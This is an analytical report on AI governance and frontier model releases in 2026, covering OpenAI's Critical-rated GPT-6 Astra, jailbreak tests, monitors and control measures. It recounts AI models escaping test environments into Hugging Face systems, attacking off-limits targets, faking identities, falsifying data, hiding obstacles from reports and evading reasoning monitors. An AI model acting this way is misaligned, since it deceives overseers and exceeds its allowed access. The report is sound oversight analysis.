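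OpenAI may have honestly intended its rule to be read this way, but it gave that reading to explain why it could release a model without the safeguards. A rule constrains a company much less if the company can decide what it means after testing the model. SB 53 at least gave critics a reason to demand an answer, and it meant that an official could in principle decide whether they or OpenAI were right.

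The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, contains no equivalent rule about safeguards for models with High cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI has not said that the dispute influenced the framework, but anyone making the same complaint about a later model would find less in it to cite.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

SB 53's rule on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to claims about flattery, privacy or how well a product works. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has wider powers over what companies tell consumers. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according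 to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

A subpoena does not establish that anyone deceived customers. The FTC generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if every word is accurate. That test suits launch posts well. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed the hidden limits on AI research in a system card of more than 300 pages but not in the post that most customers read. There are no reports that the FTC is examining this case, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether disclosure outside the post was enough.

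### Whether liability makes statements more accurate

A company that might have to defend a statement in court has a reason to check it first, but also a reason to word it so that nobody could prove it false. Suppose one developer publishes a rule that it will not release a model if novices complete more than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with the model's help. If the result is 6% and the developer releases the model anyway, the attorney general has a simple case. Suppose a second developer promises to release a model only when it judges the risk acceptable. It can release at 6% or at 20%, and the state would have to show that the judgement was dishonest or unreasonable.

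A law that punishes broken promises can discourage companies from making precise ones. The good-faith exception in SB 53 weakens this effect, since a company is not liable just because an honest and reasonable forecast turns out to be wrong. The exception gives less protection to a company that makes a firm promise and later finds it inconvenient to keep.

A company can't avoid rules about what it must include by saying less. A developer in California has to summarise its risk assessments, describe the role of outside testers and explain changes to its framework. In 2020, OpenAI didn't explain what would end the GPT-3 beta, and no law required it to. Even now, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to state in advance which result would stop a release.

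The European code comes closer, because it calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI calls its cyberattack tiers "measurable thresholds". A model reaches the second tier when it provides "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations, but OpenAI does not publish the test score that counts as substantial.

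## August and September 2026: OpenAI rates a model "Critical" and releases it

On August 7, 2026, four weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and none of the company's models had reached it before. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

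### The Hugging Face incident

Much of what OpenAI said about Astra's safeguards responded to a security failure in July. During internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. On August 26, eight days before releasing Astra, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

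OpenAI was fairly candid in the summary. It admitted that one of its teams had noticed related misbehaviour in late May, and that the leaders who handled a security problem in early July had not understood its significance. But by warning the whole world, OpenAI also spread the responsibility, and it added that many other developers' models would soon have similar abilities.

When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it said that Astra had taken no part in the incident and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, had played a smaller part. The claim about safeguards comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident and offers limited reassurance. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do, so the models involved lacked the protections that customers' versions had.

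### Four weeks of announcements

In its August 7 post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had used similar wording about biology in 2025. OpenAI said it was publishing so early to be open with the public and with security researchers. It was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and it promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

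OpenAI told Axios first. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios reported that, according to a White House official, the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of its hacking ability, and noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

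OpenAI was already preparing for a release. On August 7, it wrote that it was testing its safeguards so they would suit "a deployment of these capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release Astra.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it only after it had ended. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

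*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explained below its headline that only some aspects of training had stopped. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". Some training and testing of Astra had continued under the new rules. According to the technology site tbreak, Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the details and follow-through would matter.

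Monitoring a model took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running it. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more specific than most of OpenAI's public statements about releases, but outsiders can't see whether staff follow it.

In the same post, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework and planned to revise the framework. Sixteen days later, it released its first Critical model under the existing framework.

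OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said its safeguards were now good enough for a release. It also disclosed that it had restarted the large training run on August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the longest hold delayed those versions rather than the one OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI said Astra would be available "soon" but declined to give reporters a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

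On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). It cost the same as Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### What "Critical" means

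A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity. The second is that it can plan a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's plain-language summary of Astra's abilities matches the first condition. OpenAI's best evidence came from long tests described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas.

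Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser. The experts realised that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on an operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. On a newer set of flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its best score was 31.5%.

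Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The public evidence therefore shows that Astra could break into at least two well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI had to judge whether that amounts to "many", and it chose the higher rating. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating.

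### Why the rating did not block the release

A Critical rating does not forbid a release, but OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause such harm. A malicious person might use it to attack a well-defended system, or Astra might take a harmful action nobody had asked for. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to check conversations, and ran investigations that can end in a ban. It gave accounts that looked risky a version that refused more. To prevent unrequested actions, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

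OpenAI hired four private companies to attack the safeguards, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own automated searches, OpenAI found new ways to get help with developing attacks, and it added countermeasures. It accepts that some general jailbreaks probably exist but wants them to take considerable time and effort to find, which is close to what Anthropic said about Fable 5.

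The monitor runs alongside Astra and does not approve each action in advance, so Astra could do damage before the monitor intervenes. The monitor can't automatically pause certain API requests, and OpenAI doesn't apply it to one older interface, in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI also warned customers that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

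OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report, reasonably withholding the parts that might help attackers. The summary describes what OpenAI did to make Astra safer, but it includes no overall standard that the safeguards had to meet, so readers can't tell what result would have prevented its release.

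### The version OpenAI rated and the version it sold

A capability rating describes what a model can do with few restrictions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI noted that its benchmark results reflected "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration".

Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems. In its Blue tier, models refuse fewer requests from approved users for help with defensive work, such as studying malware or checking that a patch works. Its Red tier covers riskier authorised work, such as attacking a client's network to test its security.

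OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests for proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show attackers could use a flaw. The standard version completed 2.4% of them, and the version with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind that security testers run, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Some limits remained with Blue access. On another test, with a wider range of requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

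The public therefore got a model rated Critical without easy access to the abilities behind that rating. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) made this point in response to the view that any customer could now ask Astra to attack a hardened system. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the public version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review. But the two versions share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, so anyone who defeats the restrictions gets much closer to the version that OpenAI rated.

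OpenAI reviews each Daybreak application based on the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen security in general. Individuals can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan and a physical security key, but Red is normally open only to organisations. On August 10, in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI announced partners that would use the two tiers in their own security services. CyberScoop counted 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, in *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

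By late November, according to the programme's help page from OpenAI, the tiers gave customers the following access to Astra.

| Access | Who can get it | Safeguards on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers whose plan includes Astra | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Standard, although some other models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Reduced refusals, for work such as penetration testing and exploit development |

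OpenAI had led defenders to expect otherwise. On September 1, it said that a small group of testers would be first to use Astra for advanced security work and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Eleven weeks after the release, it was still working on the Daybreak Blue access. It had set no date, so it had not broken a promise, but the label on its September results referred to a kind of access that Blue customers still did not have with Astra.

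The delay may be sensible, since a Blue account in the wrong hands would be dangerous. But the same limits stop some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own flaws, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time.

### The 91.5% refusal rate

OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI described in the system card how it had built the tests.

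The test used a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which had been instructed to get past the defences of OpenAI's models. Half came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training material for Astra, to check whether the new resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI ran the prompts without the classifiers that protect the public product. The 95% confidence interval was 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol.

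The improvement is real, but the comparison favours Astra. The prompts were meant to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected Sol to do badly. OpenAI had also trained Astra against some of the same kinds of attack.

Neither figure measures how often a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use. Most people who ask for help with a crime do not send prompts that another AI has refined to get past a refusal, so Astra might refuse more than 91.5% of ordinary harmful requests. The public version also has classifiers that could catch some of what the model lets through.

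A determined attacker, on the other hand, will not stop after one attempt. Suppose that each attempt has a separate 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that fails once may fail every time, and a clever attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI ran another test in which the attacker could adapt, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test. OpenAI led with the simpler figure, even though the adaptive test is closer to real attacks.

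A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 87.5% on the same cybersecurity test. OpenAI noted that some of Luna's high scores might reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

### No attempts on off-limits targets

OpenAI designed another test in response to the Hugging Face incident. It gave models some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a second target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding system. The models had no permission to attack the honeypot, and OpenAI wanted to see whether they would attack it anyway when they were stuck on their assigned tasks.

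GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs (55.4% according to the system card) and Astra in none. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on September 22 with a slightly updated test, Sol's figure was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. Astra solved its assigned task only 1.3% of the time, so it usually failed without cheating, as OpenAI wanted.

For this test, OpenAI chose tasks that were nearly impossible, told the models to develop attacks, and kept the safeguards from intervening. None of these conditions exist when a customer asks Sol to fix a spreadsheet, so the result doesn't mean that Sol attacks forbidden systems in half of ordinary sessions.

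Astra's zero result is equally narrow. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the test covered only two planted targets and did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different test, in which it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Its actions included inventing identities to deceive software developers.

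Everything in that test was simulated, and Astra often suspected this. The institute could not tell whether Astra would have behaved the same way if it had believed the targets were real. Still, the "no attempts" result comes from one test, and an outside tester saw attempts in a different one. OpenAI published the outside tester's finding in the system card but left it out of its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) on release day.

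### "The most intelligent and aligned model in the world"

On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, later called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

The first claim has good support. In one test, models met a warning or an access barrier in the middle of a low-stakes office task. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next step. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. In one flagged response, Astra changed a safeguard that had blocked unreviewed code from going live.

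The claim about the whole world has much less support. The system card's alignment results compare Astra with other OpenAI models, mainly Sol, not with Claude or Gemini. Sol is also easy to beat on alignment, given its part in the July incident.

The Critical rating measures what Astra could do, while the alignment tests measure what it tends to do, so a model can be rated Critical and still do well on the tests. But evidence about a model's tendencies needs to be stronger the more damage the model could do, and two problems weaken the evidence for Astra.

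Astra often seemed to know that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had three days with the model, found signs of this in 50.6% of samples at the highest level of reasoning. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

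Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less of it. OpenAI disclosed this prominently on release day and called the trend serious. The problem also affects the evidence for good behaviour from the replay of staff coding tasks, because the monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning. A model that revealed less might have received fewer flags without behaving better.

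Gonzales saw this combination as the central tension in the launch. OpenAI had already said in the system card that it was releasing the model anyway because Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. That argument is weaker than it looks, because evidence of good behaviour is less trustworthy when people can see less of the model's reasoning.

### Two ways to read the release

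The most favorable reading is that OpenAI did roughly what a safety framework is supposed to make it do. It told the public about a worrying result the day after getting it, before it was sure. It slowed its own work, spent heavily on monitoring, and kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers. It also published findings that made its model look worse. OpenAI had written down the danger in advance, and its rule took effect when a model reached that level, whereas no rule in Anthropic's policy had required it to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Later in September, OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

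Sceptics can point to the same events. OpenAI gave Astra the highest danger rating in its framework, yet put it on general release 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's own leaders judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and they had no published standard to judge them against. The company had to repair its security after the July incident regardless of Astra's rating, so the pause doesn't show how much difference the rating alone would have made.

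The warnings were also good for business. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive security services as a critical source of revenue, and the company announced its 16 Daybreak partners three days after publicizing Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings (Fortune, 2026), which gave both companies reason to look powerful and careful.

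The rating could be accurate despite the commercial motive, and Irregular's results support the claim of a large jump in ability. There is good evidence that safety concerns slowed OpenAI's work in August, but no public evidence that they could have stopped the release of Astra.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the release date it had planned before August 7. The company gave up several weeks of sales of its best model if Astra had been due in mid-August, but almost none if it had always been due in early September. OpenAI could also say whether it set pass marks for the safeguards before testing them, whether Astra failed any round, and whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected to the release. An outside reviewer could check those answers against the full internal report without publishing the report.

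Figures from after the release would help too. OpenAI's monitor covers most of Astra's work with tools for customers, so the company could count how often the monitor stopped a task, how many of those cases were real misbehaviour, and how many attacks investigators later traced to the model. An attacker would learn very little from totals like these.

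## September to December 2026: Held-back models and slower training

On September 28, 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

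The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of its own actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

Some of this may have been a side effect of an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. Suppose an agent preparing a sales report lacks permission to open one of the files. A lazy model would leave the figures out, while one too strongly inclined to finish might look for another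 way into the file and then not mention it.

OpenAI had promised to act on faults like these. After it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it said that deception and unreliability could block a launch. On September 9, less than three weeks before OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, its chief global affairs officer wrote that the company would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI kept both promises, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer stopping a launch because of its own tests.

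The public learned of the October launch and its cancellation at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how firm the plan was. In the remarks quoted by the press, Jain did not say where the bar was or how far the model fell short of it. Holding the model back also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra and released a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

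### Why GPT-6.2 Astra passed

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had commercial reasons to want a new model by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, began by describing the quality of the model's slides, spreadsheets and code. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

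OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day, with a section on "blocker deception". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

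Leaving out known obstacles sounds a lot like one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have thought an omission was less serious than a false statement, or GPT-6.2 Astra may have misreported its work far less often than GPT-6.1 Astra did. To find out, a reader would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests and the passing score. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra can show only that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as a model OpenAI was already selling.

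Requiring each model only to match the last one on sale is a weak standard for a more capable model, because the developer accepts the same amount of misbehaviour while the damage a model could do goes up. Mowshowitz goes further and reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI did become stricter in some ways. After finding that both new models resisted jailbreaks less well, it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. It also planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to customers separately approved for Daybreak Red, the tier for riskier security work. These measures protect against malicious users, but the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra could affect anyone making an ordinary request, such as for a spreadsheet.

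### Google opens Gemini 4 Argon after 13 days

On September 30, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but withheld it from the public. AFP's headline, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), was accurate, and the article's first sentence included the words "for now". Most headlines about GPT-2 in 2019 had no such qualifier.

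The first users came through Google's Fairwind Program, which gives early access to organisations that defend important computer systems. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples and describes the aim as giving them "a critical head start". Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release review of powerful models.

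Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," in a post quoted by BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google said its Argon model had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software that hospitals use around the world. The company planned to use feedback from the first testers to strengthen the model's safeguards before expanding access, but gave no date.

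Google widened access to Gemini 4 Argon on October 13. Developers and businesses could pay to use it through the API, and subscribers to two paid plans could use it in the Gemini app, but people on the free plan could not, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* pointed out. The summary of Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), said that developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers were getting the model. The page's title in the browser tab, "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", overstated the release.

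The condition Google set in September was easy to meet, because almost any feedback and any improvement to the safeguards would satisfy it. The news coverage in October included little about whether the testers had found anything. Digital Trends and The News' *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reported the model's price, its benchmark results and its effect on Google's programmers, who submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents. Neither mentioned a change to the safeguards.

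Argon's limited preview lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's in the summer, and gave defenders just as little time to ship patches. But defenders kept an advantage after October 13. Google said it would admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind, where vetted defenders get a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity abilities that ordinary customers lack. Google moved from restricting who could use the model to restricting what most people could do with it, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

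### Gates before a model leaves the laboratory

A staged release protects the public from a model's later users, but not from harm the model causes while its developer is still training or testing it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* made this point in July, after OpenAI disclosed two incidents in one week involving models that the public could not use. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, a model got onto the internet and publicly posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

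A similar but smaller incident happened on September 20. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses. The agent was working on a search task and was supposed to have no internet access, but it sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours.

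OpenAI requires staff to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If this alert was top priority, these times indicate that staff took far too long. Otherwise, a model in training can reach the internet without triggering the company's most serious kind of alert.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it added two independent barriers. It disclosed the incident on September 25 and said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike a launch, a pause in training is known to the public only through what the company chooses to say, and it was less clear to outsiders when this pause ended than when it began. Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training had "only recently" resumed, and at the end of that month TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether the pause was over.

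On September 28, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a gate for training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star".

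By November 18, OpenAI was listing safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's fullest account of how a model moves from training to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI changes what it relies on as the model gets more freedom.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the stage begins |
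|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation before a training run continues, as OpenAI proposed in September |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages on Slack, OpenAI's source code and its infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour, including replays of staff coding tasks |
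| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It tests that isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It has also built a central switch, Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In an incident like the one in September, the switch would speed up the last step, cutting off the model, but people would still have to decide to give the order.

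Internal deployment raises the risk considerably, because a model that can edit OpenAI's source code could damage the systems meant to control it. OpenAI has a mandatory gate at this stage, which it introduced for Astra. It then uses monitor alerts from staff use as evidence when it considers a public release. This lets OpenAI learn from deployment without testing the model on the public, although Hugging Face could object that outsiders are still exposed.

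The account describes tests and the possible consequences of failing them, which include a pause or a withheld model, but it is less specific about who decides and what counts as passing. OpenAI checks whether the protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision.

Gates this early make sense because a model used for research could corrupt the results used to judge it before it reaches a gate for public release. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Its tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. The system card describes how a model used for research could alter test results or mislead the people running an experiment. If nobody noticed, the damage could weaken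 the safety measures for later models.

### Anthropic expects to cross a threshold

On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It did so in an amended S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public. The threshold is a doubling of the 2018 to 2024 pace, and it applies whether Anthropic has observed the change or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

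Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

METR measured a doubling, which Anthropic had said it only expected, but METR used a more recent baseline than Anthropic's. If progress during METR's baseline period was already at least as fast as in 2018 to 2024, METR's result would put Anthropic at or beyond the threshold for the tasks METR measured. But the threshold covers AI progress as a whole, and AI may be improving faster at well-specified tasks, which are easier to train on and to score, than at others.

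The wording does not change whether the threshold applies, but it affects how Anthropic's earlier statements look. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had declared in November that it had already observed a doubling, people would have asked when the doubling began and whether the August report should have mentioned it. A statement about the future avoids those questions. It also gives an earlier warning, which is the purpose of a threshold, even though Anthropic could have waited for proof.

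Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers, which may be true. METR's conclusion is public, but readers have to trust both that conclusion and Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them in an S-1, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose something this important in its filing. The warning that AI is about to speed up AI research could also benefit Anthropic, because investors may read it as a promise of growth.

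Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy only recommends stronger protections at this point, except in the two situations in which the company still promised to delay.

### The evaluators Altman promised

METR could judge Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic let it see internal data. In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as its employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also made commitments at the White House that month, in an agreement that Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord.

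On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested its models before. The other two were Transluce, which studies how to evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire, which examines what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can use what employees say in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
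| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It covers one run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

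Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine unreleased models, training data and alerts from monitors. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can tell readers how that weakens the conclusions. METR can decide what to look for within its one run.

The assessors don't get the same access as employees. Mowshowitz points out that they can't read Slack, can talk only to certain people and are there for a short time. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its White House commitments but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may be right about the commitments but has not met the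 pledge.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from what Altman had promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why there was any negotiation when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three have a reason to be critical, since OpenAI had apparently dismissed them over how they shared information with an outside safety group, but anyone can check their main complaint by comparing the pledge with the published terms.

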